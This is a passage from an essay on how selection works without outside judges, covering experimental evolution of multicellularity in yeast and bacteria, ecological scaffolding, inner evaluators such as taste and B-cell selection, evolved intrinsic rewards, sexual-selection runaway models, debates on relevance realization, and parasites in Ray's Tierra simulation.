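A group's average fitness is $1+4p$, so the between-group term is four times the variance in $p$ between groups. The within-group term is the average of $-p(1-p)$, which is minus the average variance within groups. Cooperation therefore spreads only if more than a fifth of all the variation lies between groups. In the example, the between-group share is 36%. If individuals formed new groups of ten at random each generation, that share would average 10%, and defectors would win. If a single cell founded each group and its offspring matched it, all the variation would lie between groups, and cooperators would leave five offspring for every one that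 defectors left.

### Yeast that sinks

Experiments on the origin of multicellular life can separate what selection produces from what the researchers supply. In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity* (2012), Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues grew ten populations of baker's yeast, which normally lives as single cells. Every day they let the tubes stand for 45 minutes and moved only the bottom hundredth of the liquid to fresh medium. After a week, they replaced the wait with a brief spin in a centrifuge. Clumps sink faster than single cells, and by the 60th transfer snowflake-shaped clusters dominated all ten populations.

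The clusters form because daughter cells stay attached to their mothers. When a cluster is large enough, a branch breaks off and grows into a new cluster. Small clusters don't break, so each has a juvenile phase before it reproduces. The researchers then varied how long some populations had to sink. After 35 more transfers, clusters in populations given only five minutes to sink grew to more than twice their earlier size before reproducing.

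Some cells also died in a way that helped the cluster. Populations that sank faster had evolved more programmed cell death, although it never affected more than 2% of cells. Dead cells seem to act as weak points where branches can break off, so a large cluster can release more and smaller offspring. When the researchers used a chemical to raise the share of dying cells in an early strain from 0.2% to 2.7%, its offspring shrank from 40% of the parent's size to less than 30%. Death ends a solitary yeast cell's reproduction, but when a cell in a cluster dies, its close relatives carry the same genes and may leave more descendants as a result.

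Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023), in *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, continued selecting for size for 600 days, or about 3,000 generations. They began with yeast that already formed snowflake clusters because they had deleted a gene. In the five populations that could not use oxygen, clusters grew from about 100 cells to 450,000 and became about 20,000 times larger by volume, visible to the naked eye. Their cells became longer and their branches tangled together, so a cluster could hold together even after some connections between cells broke. The material went from weaker than gelatin to as tough as wood. Clusters of yeast that could use oxygen grew only about sixfold, probably because oxygen didn't reach far enough into larger clusters.

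The experiment has since reached 1,000 days. In *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment*, Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025) found that yeast with four sets of chromosomes instead of two had become dominant within 50 days in all ten populations. Yeast in other experiments usually loses the extra sets within a few hundred generations, but here they lasted nearly 5,000. Extra chromosomes make cells larger and longer, which makes clusters larger. When the researchers selected against large clusters instead, 22 of 40 populations lost some of the extra DNA. In the yeast that couldn't use oxygen, the doubled genome later allowed cells to gain or lose individual chromosomes, which contributed to the clusters' great size. As with the first chromosomes, a change that spread for an immediate benefit affected what could evolve later.

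Selection didn't have to produce everything that large yeast clusters needed. *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* reports that the cells' metabolism changes the density of the surrounding liquid, and the resulting flow brings food to large clusters, so the yeast didn't first have to evolve anything like blood vessels.

### Cheats as seeds

The cells in a snowflake yeast cluster are close relatives, so selection does little to favor competition among them. The cellulose mats of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, the bacterium that Barnett and colleagues used, are less stable. Mutants that make no cellulose, called cheats, save the resources needed to make it and still get oxygen from the mat, so they spread until the mat collapses. Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*,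 tested whether cheats could instead serve as seeds for new mats.

The lines alternated between six days as a mat and three days as cheats, a cycle much like the one Barnett and colleagues later used. A line also ended if its mat collapsed early. When the researchers started 120 lines and replaced none that failed, all 120 had died out by the sixth generation.

They then divided another 120 lines into 15 sets of eight. Within each set, they applied the replacement rule described earlier. After ten generations, the evolved lines left more new mats than their ancestors did, but each mat contained fewer cells. The most successful line had acquired a genetic switch. Damage to a DNA repair gene made copying slips common in a run of seven identical letters in another gene, and these slips turned cellulose production on and off. The switch arose once and spread through all eight lines in its set.

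In a control experiment, the replacement rule was the same, but mat-forming cells founded both stages. These lines also left more mats, but their mats contained more cells, and fewer of them produced cheats. The replacement rule therefore favoured reliable switching only when a line had to pass through both forms to survive.

Hammerschmidt and colleagues concluded that the fitness of lines had become "decoupled" from that of cells. *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022), co-written by several of the original researchers, discusses the limits of that metaphor. One limit is that the fitness of a cell and its line agree when we follow the cells for longer. A cell that divides quickly for six days but never produces the next form has no descendants two weeks later. The bacteria divide about once an hour, while a line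 reproduces every nine days, so the life cycle changed how long a cell's success had to last.

Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, continued the winning line for ten more generations. They also tested a version in which they had disabled the switch by repairing the damaged gene. In larger vials, where mats collapsed more easily, the lines without a switch nearly died out. Then a mutation in a different repair gene restored rapid switching, and every line alive at the end descended from the one in which it arose. Without that mutation, all 48 lines would have died out by the third generation.

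In ordinary vials, lines that already had the switch rarely failed, and after the third generation they got worse at completing the cycle. Doulcier and colleagues think this happened because few lines failed and had to be replaced, which weakened selection between lines while selection among the cells in each line continued. The new standard of success apparently lasted only as long as lines that failed to meet it kept dying out.

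| Experiment | What the researchers imposed | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Ratcliff and colleagues | Only the fastest-sinking yeast survived | Clusters, a juvenile stage, more programmed cell death |
| Bozdag and colleagues | A gene deletion that formed clusters, and selection for faster sinking | Longer cells, tangled branches, visible size |
| Tong and colleagues | The same conditions for 1,000 days | Four sets of chromosomes |
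| Hammerschmidt and colleagues | Separate vials, a two-stage cycle, single-cell founders, replacement of failed lines | More reliable switching and, in one set, a genetic switch |
| Doulcier and colleagues | The same cycle, in ordinary and larger vials | A replacement switch and longer-lasting mats |

The researchers did not rate clusters or mats for how well they worked as organisms. Sinking sorted the yeast, much as holes sort the balls in Sober's toy. With the bacteria, the researchers acted as evaluators, inspecting each line for the form required to pass each stage. In other experiments, selection comes from another species. *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation* reports that single-celled algae evolved simple multicellular forms in two of five populations that lived with a predator for about 750 generations. No such forms appeared in the populations without a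 predator, and the evolved strains kept theirs for four years after the predator was gone.

### How a pond can supply group reproduction

The bacterial experiment avoids the problem of how group reproduction starts. Selection can improve how groups reproduce only if they already reproduce in some way. As the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Ecological scaffolding* explains, group reproduction can't cause its own evolution.

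Black, Bourrat and Rainey (2020), in *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality*, propose that the environment can first supply the conditions for selection among groups. Imagine mats of bacteria attached to separate reeds in a pond. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats distinct, so mats can differ. When one sinks, cells from another can drift to the empty reed and start a new mat, which tends to resemble the mat its cells came from. The pond has given the mats variation, differential reproduction and heredity, Lewontin's three conditions, although the bacteria have evolved nothing for living in groups. In the laboratory, glass vials take the place of the reeds.

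The models that Black and colleagues studied need only scattered patches of food and some movement between them. To see how much this arrangement can affect selection, suppose one cell founds each patch, and a patch can feed 1,024 cells. Fast cells double every day and slow cells every two days. Once a patch reaches 1,024 cells, its food is gone and the population halves each day.

| Cells ready to leave a patch | Fast founder | Slow founder |
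|---|---|---|
| If cells leave on day 8 | 256 | 16 |
| If cells leave on day 20 | 1 | 1,024 |

In a patch with one founder of each type, fast cells would always outnumber slow ones. If each type founds its own patch and the cells leave late, slow cells outnumber fast ones by a thousand to one. Whatever sets the time of departure, perhaps a seasonal flood, determines whether slow growth is an advantage, without comparing patches.

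The pond is a thought experiment. *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* notes how little biologists agree about what starts and ends a transition. A group probably has to take over some of what its surroundings did to become an organism in its own right. *Individuality Through Ecology* suggests that a scaffold can be another living thing, which then becomes part of the new individual. The bacterial mats are still far from independent because they need someone to move them between vials. Snowflake yeast has gone further because its clusters break up by themselves. Ratcliff and colleagues grew three populations of it through 35 transfers without selecting for sinking, and saw no single-celled strain take over.

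People could also build scaffolds on purpose. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* considers engineering transitions this way, including partnerships in which humans and AI eventually replicate as a single unit. Unlike reeds, the designers of such a scaffold would need some idea of which partnerships should multiply.

### How organisms limit conflict, and how cancer brings it back

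Most animals begin life as a single fertilised egg. This bottleneck removes nearly all inherited differences between the cells of one body, so selection within the body has little variation to act on at first. Snowflake yeast has a similar bottleneck without having evolved a defence against cheats. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* explains that the bottleneck results from the shape of the cluster. A branch that breaks off descends from the single cell at its base, so a mutant soon ends up in a cluster of its own kind.

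Sexual reproduction creates a different conflict because it brings together genes from two parents. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives each of a parent's two versions of a gene an equal chance of reaching an offspring. A version that got into 90% of a carrier's eggs and sperm would reach 1.8 times as many offspring as one that got into half. While rare, it could spread even if it left its carriers with 40% fewer offspring. When meiosis is fair, a gene can usually do better only by helping the whole organism.

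Early in development, many animals also set aside the cells that will become eggs or sperm. If a liver cell later acquires a mutation that makes it divide faster, its descendants may take over part of the liver, but they can't pass the mutation to the animal's offspring.

These defences may matter less than how groups form. *The major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2015) concludes that group formation and certain ecological conditions repeatedly drove transitions, while mechanisms that actively suppress competition had a minor role at many key points. The calculation with cooperators also showed that groups with single founders favour cooperation without policing. But a bottleneck doesn't stop outside cells from joining a group later. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* describes a single-celled yeast that attaches to snowflake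 clusters of the same species, sinks with them and grows faster than they do.

A bottleneck can't prevent new mutations during an organism's life either. In cancer, mutations allow some of the body's cells to multiply when they shouldn't, and selection among cells favours those that divide more or resist being killed. These cells resemble the defectors in group A, which spread within their group while reducing what it can produce. Most cancer lineages die with the body they arose in, but a few have outlived it, including a facial tumour that Tasmanian devils pass to one another by biting. Selection on whole animals favours defences against cancer, but only weakly against cancers that usually appear after an animal has had most of its offspring. Selection among cells therefore continues inside organisms whose ancestors became multicellular hundreds of millions of years ago.

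### Does the list describe a pattern?

Critics say the transitions are too different to count as one kind of event. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* reports that they faulted the original list for lacking theoretical unity. For example, the origin of human societies didn't turn free-living people into parts that can reproduce only through a larger individual. Biologists still disagree about this case. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, discuss proposals that human society is, or may become, a new level of individual. Szathmáry replies that the theory always covered both individuality and inheritance, and never held that every transition had every feature.

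The critics have a good case against treating the list as a law of progress. But two transitions on it, the origins of mitochondria and of animals, are enough to show that both the unit that reproduces and what helps it succeed can change without anyone redefining success.

Rarity is a more serious problem for predicting such changes. According to Szathmáry, multicellularity arose more than 20 times but led to spectacular forms only in plants, animals and fungi. Mitochondria appear to have originated once among surviving lineages. We can't estimate the odds from that one success, because humans could ask about it only on a planet where it had happened, whether such events are likely or extraordinarily rare. There may also have been other cases that left no trace.

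Survivors are a biased sample in other ways. Ratcliff and colleagues note that the forms between single cells and complex organisms have died out, so we know little about what most early multicellular groups were like. Some lineages may also have become multicellular and then returned to single cells. Isaksson, Lind and Libby modelled single cells under stresses such as drought and antibiotics in *Adaptive evolutionary trajectories in complexity* (2025). Multicellularity and specialised cells often evolved, but populations could lose them again when a later mutation dealt with the same stress more simply.

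The bacterial experiments preserve the failures that history usually hides, including all of the first 120 lines that Hammerschmidt and colleagues started.

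## Does evolution build judges of its own?

When a line of bacteria in those experiments failed to switch, it died out. Animals often get a warning that doesn't kill them. A rat can spit out bitter food, and if a food makes it sick, it usually avoids that food afterwards. The rat's nervous system represents how good the food is, and the rat acts on that representation, so the rat contains an evaluator. Selection produced this evaluator because rats that couldn't detect poison left fewer descendants.

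### Tests that stand in for death

The psychologist Donald Campbell gave an influential account of such inner tests in 1974. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* credits him with naming that field, which studies knowledge from an evolutionary point of view. Principia Cybernetica Web, a site about systems theory, summarises his account in three ideas. First, the most basic trials are blind, meaning that nothing indicates beforehand which will work, and the environment eliminates the bad ones. Second, a lineage or an animal can use what it has retained from successful trials to test new ones internally, before the environment does. Campbell called such a test a vicarious selector, because it takes the place of selection by the environment. Third, the tests form a nested hierarchy, in which each test can itself vary and undergo selection.

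Taste is a vicarious selector for food, and pain is one for injury. Thought can be one too. A climber who imagines a jump and decides against it has rejected a bad option without falling.

Suppose an animal tries ten unfamiliar foods, each with a one-in-five chance of being deadly. With no sense of taste, it has an 11% chance of surviving all ten. If bitterness makes it reject nine poisons out of ten, the chance rises to 82%. Genes for tasting bitterness could therefore spread even if they also put the animal off some wholesome food. Ordinary selection is enough to spread them because the taster, unlike a mutator, benefits during its own life.

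Inner tests also supply far more feedback than death does, because an animal dies only once but can feel hunger, pain and disgust many times a day. In Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*, the computer scientist David Ackley says he settled on death when looking for the least informative teacher possible.

Campbell's own claim was much broader. Gary Cziko's *Without Miracles* quotes him as calling blind variation and selective retention "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". Cziko concedes that such a claim can be worded so that it is true by definition. Bickhard and Campbell's *Variations in Variation and Selection* describes variation and selection more modestly, as the form of explanation best suited to cases where one thing fits another. Even the modest version is awkward for the view that improvement always requires an evaluator, because if selection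 produced the first evaluators, it must have worked before there were any.

### Selection inside a lymph node

The immune system contains a vicarious selector that runs a whole evolutionary process in a few weeks. B cells are white blood cells that carry receptors on their surface and can later release them as antibodies. After an infection or a vaccination, some B cells whose receptors bind the invader gather in lymph nodes and go through repeated rounds of mutation and selection:

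1. The cells divide, and an enzyme mutates their antibody genes. About one letter in a thousand changes per division, roughly a million times the normal rate, while most of the genome is left alone.
2. The cells move to a region where other cells display pieces of the invader, called antigen. B cells with better receptors pull off more of it.
3. Each B cell breaks up its antigen and shows the fragments on its surface. Helper T cells give survival signals to the B cells that show the most.
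4. B cells that get too little help die. The others divide again or leave to make antibodies.

In 2017 Christian Mayer and colleagues estimated that up to half of the B cells in these sites die every six hours. Suppose a better binder starts as one cell in a thousand and leaves twice as many descendants per round as its rivals. Its descendants will make up half of the population after ten rounds, or less than two weeks at about one round a day.

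Selection among B cells passes the test for an evaluator that the flask of bacteria failed, because the record can be altered without altering the candidates. The record is the number of antigen fragments on a B cell's surface. In 2010 Gabriel Victora and colleagues got extra antigen into some B cells in mice by a route that bypassed the receptors. Those cells received more help from T cells and multiplied, even though their receptors were no better.

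The mutations are as blind as any others, although the immune system confines them to the genes where they are most likely to help, much as contingency loci do in bacteria. The evaluator is also imperfect, because it selects for binding, while protecting the body depends on disabling the invader. HIV particles carry many broken copies of their surface protein, and antibodies that bind these well may do nothing to stop the virus. Some B cells come to bind the body's own tissues, which can cause autoimmune disease. Only selection among whole animals, over many generations, can change the rules that determine which B cells survive.

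### Inheriting a sense of good and bad

An inner test can also help selection find something it would otherwise miss. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes a model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan in which a network has 20 possible connections. Each connection has a gene that makes it present, absent or learnable. Only one of the 1,048,576 complete settings works, and a network with one wrong connection does as badly as a network with all 20 wrong.

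During its life, a network guesses its learnable connections at random, up to 1,000 times. If ten connections are already correct and ten are learnable, each guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, and the network has a 62% chance of finding the answer in its lifetime. With only five left to learn, it needs about 32 guesses on average. Networks that find the answer sooner have more offspring, so selection can now favour partial solutions. In the simulations, evolution found networks with every connection correct from birth only when the networks could learn. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. The model has a built-in evaluator, because it assumes that a network can detect when its guess is correct.

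Ackley and Michael Littman let the evaluator evolve as well, in a simulation they published in 1991. Their agents moved around a grid that contained food, predators and hiding places. Each agent inherited two neural networks. An evaluation network rated the agent's current situation and stayed the same for life. An action network chose where to move and learned from the ratings. If the rating rose after a move, the agent became more likely to make similar moves.

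The program never scored the agents. They died if they ran out of energy or met a predator, and could reproduce once they had stored enough energy. So selection could shape what the agents treated as good without any outside measure of how well they were doing.

Populations that both learned and evolved lasted longest before going extinct. Those that only learned lasted almost as long, while those that only evolved died out much sooner. This shows that learning from an inner evaluator greatly helped populations survive. It is weaker evidence that evolving the evaluator helped, since populations did nearly as well when selection never improved it.

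In early generations, the genes for rating nearby food varied little between agents, while the genes for initial behaviour varied more. Later the pattern reversed. Ackley and Littman argue that agents at first had to learn to approach food, so they needed to rate it highly. Once agents approached food from birth, the rating mattered less and its genes could vary more. If the food had then changed, these agents would presumably have had a less reliable guide for learning how to respond.

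Ackley also tried to do better than selection. According to *Out of Control*, he edited the genes of some highly successful agents so they could use resources they had been neglecting. Individually, the edited agents did better than any before them, but their populations stayed small, and Ackley doubted they would last more than 300 generations.

### Which inner rewards would selection favour?

It might seem that the best inner evaluator would simply reward whatever counts as fitness. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), show why it often wouldn't. They define the optimal reward function for a learning agent as the one that gives the highest expected fitness once the agent has learned from it:

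$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathrm{E}\big[F(h)\big].$$

Here $h$ is the agent's whole life history when it learns from reward $r$ in an environment drawn at random, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that history. The search includes rewards that copy fitness directly, so the optimal reward does at least as well as those.

In their first experiment, an agent lived on a six-by-six grid with two boxes in randomly chosen corners. A closed box held food, which escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. Fitness was the number of meals in a lifetime of 10,000 steps. The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions, none of which depended on where the agent was.

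| Agent's state | Best reward found | Best reward based only on eating |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, opening a box while the other is open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, opening a box while the other is closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |

The best reward function gave the agent a reward for opening boxes, which is worth nothing in itself. Agents with this reward learned to run back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while agents rewarded only for eating tended to wait beside one box. In a second version, the boxes held no food for the first half of a longer life. The best reward function again favoured opening them, so the agents had already learned how to get food by the time it appeared. Some reward functions rewarded opening too much, and their agents kept both boxes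 open even more often but didn't take the time to eat.

Singh and colleagues suggest that this is why animals find exploration and play rewarding. But they tried the reward functions one after another and chose to count meals as fitness. The experiment therefore indicates which inner rewards selection would favour, but it doesn't show that mutation and selection would find them.

The best reward may also depend on what others do. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when all the agents in a population are learning, each one's environment keeps changing, and so does the reward that best matches fitness. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018), researchers evolved a population of reward networks separately from the agents' behaviour, with five agents sharing each network. An agent's own score determined whether its behaviour was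 copied, but the group's total score determined whether the reward network was copied. Rewards that served the group could therefore evolve, even though behaviour was still selected by individual score.

### When the inner test is wrong

Selection can correct an inner test only in situations that arise. Oystercatchers, for example, will leave their own eggs to sit on an artificial one far too large for any oystercatcher to have laid. The biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues collected many cases of supernormal stimuli, artificial objects that provoke a stronger response than natural ones.

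An egg's size is a measurable proxy for its health. Among real eggs, a bird that prefers the largest and a bird that prefers large eggs up to a sensible limit make the same choices, so selection can't favour one over the other. Their choices first differ when they are offered the giant egg.

People now create such situations by accident. In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, which were brown, shiny and bumpy like an enormous female. The bottles scored very high on the beetles' inner test, and the beetles had no way to detect the mistake.

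Natural selection can eventually correct an animal's faulty judgment. Australia had no native toads when people introduced the poisonous cane toad in 1935, and many predators died from eating it. In 2006 Ben Phillips and Richard Shine compared black snakes from areas with and without toads. Snakes from areas with toads were less willing to eat them and better able to tolerate their poison. The researchers couldn't teach other snakes to avoid toads, so they attributed the difference to evolution in fewer than 23 generations. The snakes' judgment of what was safe to eat improved because snakes with worse judgment died.

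### Judges that evolve with what they judge

A peahen judges which peacock will father her young, unlike a hunting bird, which judges which moth to eat. Mate choice is therefore a natural evaluator that helps determine who reproduces. This evaluator can change along with the candidates, because sons and daughters inherit genes for both the ornament and the preference.

Ronald Fisher saw that a mating preference could reinforce itself. If many females prefer long tails, a female who mates with a long-tailed male will tend to have attractive sons. Her young also inherit her preference, so genes for long tails and genes for preferring them end up in the same individuals. As long tails become more common, so does the preference for them.

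Mark Kirkpatrick's model of 1982 shows how far this can go. Suppose an ornament kills 20% of the males that have it before they can breed. Choosy females are three times as likely to choose an ornamented male as a plain one, and the other females mate at random. Let $p$ be the share of choosy females. When the ornament is rare, its bearers get $1+2p$ times as many matings per survivor as plain males. This makes up for the deaths if

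$$0.8\,(1+2p) = 1, \quad\text{or}\quad p = 12.5\%.$$

When nearly every male has the ornament, a plain male is 1.25 times as likely to survive as an ornamented one but gets $1-2p/3$ times as many matings, where $p$ is the fraction of females that are choosy. These effects cancel when $p$ is 30%. The ornament spreads to every male if more than 30% of females are choosy, and disappears if fewer than 12.5% are. In between, the population settles on a mixture, with half of the males ornamented if about 21% of females are choosy. Choosy females are at no disadvantage in this model, so chance can move the population from one of these outcomes to another. None of these outcomes gives males better survival than having no ornaments.

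Russell Lande's model of 1981 treats the ornament and the preference as matters of degree, and gives the condition for a runaway. Let $z$ be the average tail length beyond the length that is best for survival, and $y$ the average strength of the preference. Suppose it takes a preference of $k$ to maintain each extra unit of tail. Selection for longer tails is then proportional to $y-kz$. Let $G$ be the genetic variance in tail length, and $B$ the genetic covariance of tail and preference. Each generation, tails change by $\tfrac12 G(y-kz)$ and drag the preference along by $\tfrac12 B(y-kz)$. (The half is there because selection acts only on males.) The gap between preference and tail therefore changes by

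$$\Delta(y-kz) = \tfrac12\,(B-kG)\,(y-kz).$$

If $B$ is less than $kG$, the gap closes and the population settles where $y = kz$. It can settle at any tail length, provided that the preference matches it. If $B$ is greater than $kG$, the gap grows and both traits run away together until something outside the model stops them, such as too few males surviving or too little genetic variation.

A 1994 experiment by Gerald Wilkinson and Paul Reillo supports the link between a male trait and the female preference for it. They bred stalk-eyed flies, whose eyes sit at the ends of long stalks, and selected only on the males' eye span. After 13 generations, females from the lines with short eye spans preferred males with short ones, while females from the other lines still preferred long ones.

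On the rival good-genes account, a female's preference for large ornaments helps her have healthier offspring, because growing one takes so many resources that perhaps only a healthy male can do it. In 1994 Marion Petrie found that the young of peacocks with more elaborate trains grew faster and survived better. But a 1999 review of many species by Anders Møller and Rauno Alatalo found that fathers' ornaments explained only about 1.5% of the variation in offspring survival. A later review by Zofia Prokop and colleagues found better evidence that attractive fathers have attractive sons than that they have healthier young.

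The answer probably differs between species. If choosing a mate reduces survival or reproduction, selection tends to eliminate a preference that brings no benefit, which favors the good-genes account in theory. But Fisher's process can also exaggerate a preference that began as a useful guide. An evaluator that evolves with its candidates can therefore keep giving high scores that reflect little except its own preferences. AI evaluators that evolve with the agents they score carry the same risk.

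### Where does relevance come from?

Each of these evaluators ranks options on some scale, such as bitterness or tail length. Something must also settle which scales matter. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that organisms do this for themselves and that no algorithm can fully do it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An organism lives in a "large world", where problems are vague and nobody could list everything that might matter. An algorithm works in a "small world", whose categories a programmer has supplied.
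2. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to pick out what is relevant to it. Rules of thumb don't remove this step, because the organism must first recognise which rule suits the situation.
3. No algorithm can carry out this step completely. Relevant things have no property in common across all situations, and a program that searched for the right way to frame a problem would need a frame for that search, and so on without end.
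4. Things are relevant only in relation to a goal, so an account of relevance has to explain where goals come from.
5. A living cell supplies its own first goal. Its enzymes drive the reactions that make its parts, including more enzymes, and if this stops, the cell dies. What keeps the cell going is good for it, and what stops it is bad.
6. Machines don't make themselves and have nothing to lose, so their purposes come from outside. Nothing is relevant *to* them.

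Jaeger and colleagues use the term "relevance realization" for the process by which organisms pick out what matters, and they liken it to natural selection. Nothing is relevant in every situation, just as no trait is fit in every environment. An organism also has competing tendencies, such as exploring for something new and exploiting what it has already found, and the balance between them shifts as each succeeds or fails. Its goals, its possible actions and the opportunities around it keep changing one another. None of this requires awareness. A bacterium that swims up a sugar gradient distinguishes good from bad because of trial and error among its ancestors.

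Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman had applied similar premises to AI in 2022. They focus on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings offer to an agent with goals. An engine block can power a tractor, hold down papers or crack a coconut. No list of its uses could be complete, and we cannot deduce one use from another. They argue that organisms can find and exploit new affordances, but that algorithms cannot go beyond the possibilities implied by their code. If so, no algorithm can have the general intelligence that organisms have, and no simulation can capture how evolution keeps opening up new possibilities.

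### Replies from computationalists

Jaeger and colleagues use "computationalism" for the view that cognition is a kind of algorithmic information processing. A computationalist would reply that finding what is relevant is part of solving the problem. The third step is the most vulnerable to this reply. A system doesn't need a complete list of relevant things to respond to a new one, any more than a person needs a list of all possible sentences to understand this one. A current language model can readily suggest cracking a coconut on an engine block. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that the model learned about coconuts from people who wanted to eat them, but that is about where its sense of relevance came from, not whether an algorithm can have one.

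The regress in the third step is also less of a problem than it seems, because a system can start with an inherited frame and change that frame when it fails. Jaeger and colleagues explain the bacterium this way, describing its responses as evolved habits with little flexibility. If trial and error by its ancestors can stop the regress for a bacterium, the same process could stop it for a program that varies and undergoes selection.

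Jaeger and colleagues also rely on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that computation can never completely capture a system whose parts all produce one another. Rosen's argument is disputed. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed this kind of circular production in a standard formal model of computation. Kleene's theorem, which allowed the program in Moser and colleagues' proof to refer to its own code, also shows that self-reference alone doesn't put a system beyond algorithms. Jaeger and colleagues can still say that a simulated cell doesn't actually build itself, just as a simulated storm doesn't produce real rain. That is a good reason not to call the simulation alive, but it doesn't show that the simulation misses anything the cell can do.

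The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already challenged the distinction between inner and outside purposes in 1987. He imagined someone who wants to survive for centuries in a hibernation capsule and builds a robot to protect it. The robot has to find energy, avoid threats and make plans its designer never considered. Dennett argued that if the robot's goals aren't really its own because they derive from its designer's, then ours aren't really our own either, because they derive from natural selection, which built us to preserve genes.

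The more plausible difference is that an organism must achieve its purpose to keep existing. A bacterium falls apart if it stops finding food, while a chess program still runs if it loses every game. But this difference depends on how the machine is built. A robot that had to find its own energy and replace its own parts would also break down if it failed, whether or not an algorithm controlled it.

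### Is selection enough?

Jaeger and colleagues hold that self-making organization had to exist before natural selection could. Spiegelman's RNA is difficult to reconcile with this. The molecules made none of their own building blocks and didn't repair themselves, yet they met Lewontin's three conditions, and resistance to a chemical that slows copying mattered whenever the chemical was present. Selection can therefore determine which differences affect survival without any self-maintenance. (The copying enzyme did come from living things, and Jaeger and colleagues might reply that they mean open-ended evolution. The RNA mostly got shorter.)

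But the chemical didn't matter to the RNA the way poison matters to a rat, which detects it and acts to protect itself. For something to matter to an individual during its life, the individual has to adjust what it does according to how well it is doing. Self-maintenance gives it a reason to do so, which is the most convincing part of Jaeger and colleagues' case.

Self-maintenance does not fully explain what organisms pursue, though. During mating, the male Australian redback spider somersaults onto the female's fangs, and she often eats him. In 1996 Maydianne Andrade found that males that were eaten mated for longer and fertilised more eggs. If survival were the only standard, the somersault would be a mistake. Jaeger and colleagues call survival only a lower bound on what is good for an organism, but here selection has favoured reproduction over survival.

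Selection seems to explain why organisms respond to some things and ignore others, while self-maintenance explains why those responses can go well or badly for the organism itself. Neither requires an outside judge of relevance. In *Scaling Relevance Realization from Life to Mind*, Kroner (2025) proposes that relevance takes on new forms as organisms become more complex, and asks what it takes for a living system to have a mind.

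Ackley and Littman's agents are a borderline case. They had to keep up their energy or die, and they inherited their own sense of what was good. But they didn't build their own bodies, and the programmers gave their world food, predators and hiding places, but nothing like a beer bottle.

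## What happens when programs compete without a scoring function?

Researchers can run the same digital world of self-copying programs hundreds of times to find out which outcomes are likely. Biologists can't restart evolution on Earth to do the same.

### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote one program of 80 instructions that finds its own beginning and end, reserves some memory and copies itself there. Programs took turns using the processor, and random errors altered their code. When the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, usually the oldest first. By then, about 375 programs were competing for processor time and memory.

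Ray designed the first program only to copy itself, and he included no score for anything else. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million executed instructions, and a single mutation could produce one. The original program marks its end with the pattern 1110 and its copying routine with 1100. If a mutation flips the third digit of 1100, the program finds an end mark too early and copies only its first 45 instructions. The offspring lacks the copying routine, but it can still reproduce if a complete program is nearby, because programs in Tierra can run each other's code, though they can't overwrite it.

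Other ways of living followed:

| Program | Instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | Runs its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Runs its own routine, and the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| New parasite | 51 | Can live alongside the resistant host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Captures the processor of any parasite that runs its code |
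| Social program | 61 | Can copy itself only next to similar programs |
| Cheat | 27 | Sits between two social programs and captures the processor as it passes |

Parasites could also preserve variety. Ray started a community with 20 sizes of host and turned mutation off. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes remained. When Ray added a parasite to the same community, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite.

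Whether genomes shrank depended on how Ray divided processor time among programs. Copying each instruction takes about ten steps, so a program of length $L$ needs time proportional to $L$ to copy itself. If it receives time proportional to $L^p$, it reproduces at a rate proportional to $L^{p-1}$. When every program gets an equal slice ($p=0$), a program half as long reproduces about twice as fast. Small parasites multiplied under these conditions, much as Spiegelman's RNA shortened when selection favoured speed. With $p=1$, length doesn't directly affect the rate of reproduction. Programs then stayed near 80 instructions for at least 178 million steps before growing to between 400 and 800 instructions within another million or two steps. In one run that favoured length, they grew beyond 23,000 instructions.

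Ray wrote that the creatures "invent their own fitness functions". This is a fair description of the parasites, whose success depended on which other programs were around, but Ray's settings largely determined whether short programs did better than long ones.

The reaper was also a crude evaluator. It deleted programs from the top of a queue, and a program moved up when one of its instructions produced an error. If someone had moved a program to the top, the reaper would have deleted it sooner, even with the same code. But the queue recorded only age and errors, and Ray had not designed it to favour parasitism or resistance.

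### Avida's rewards

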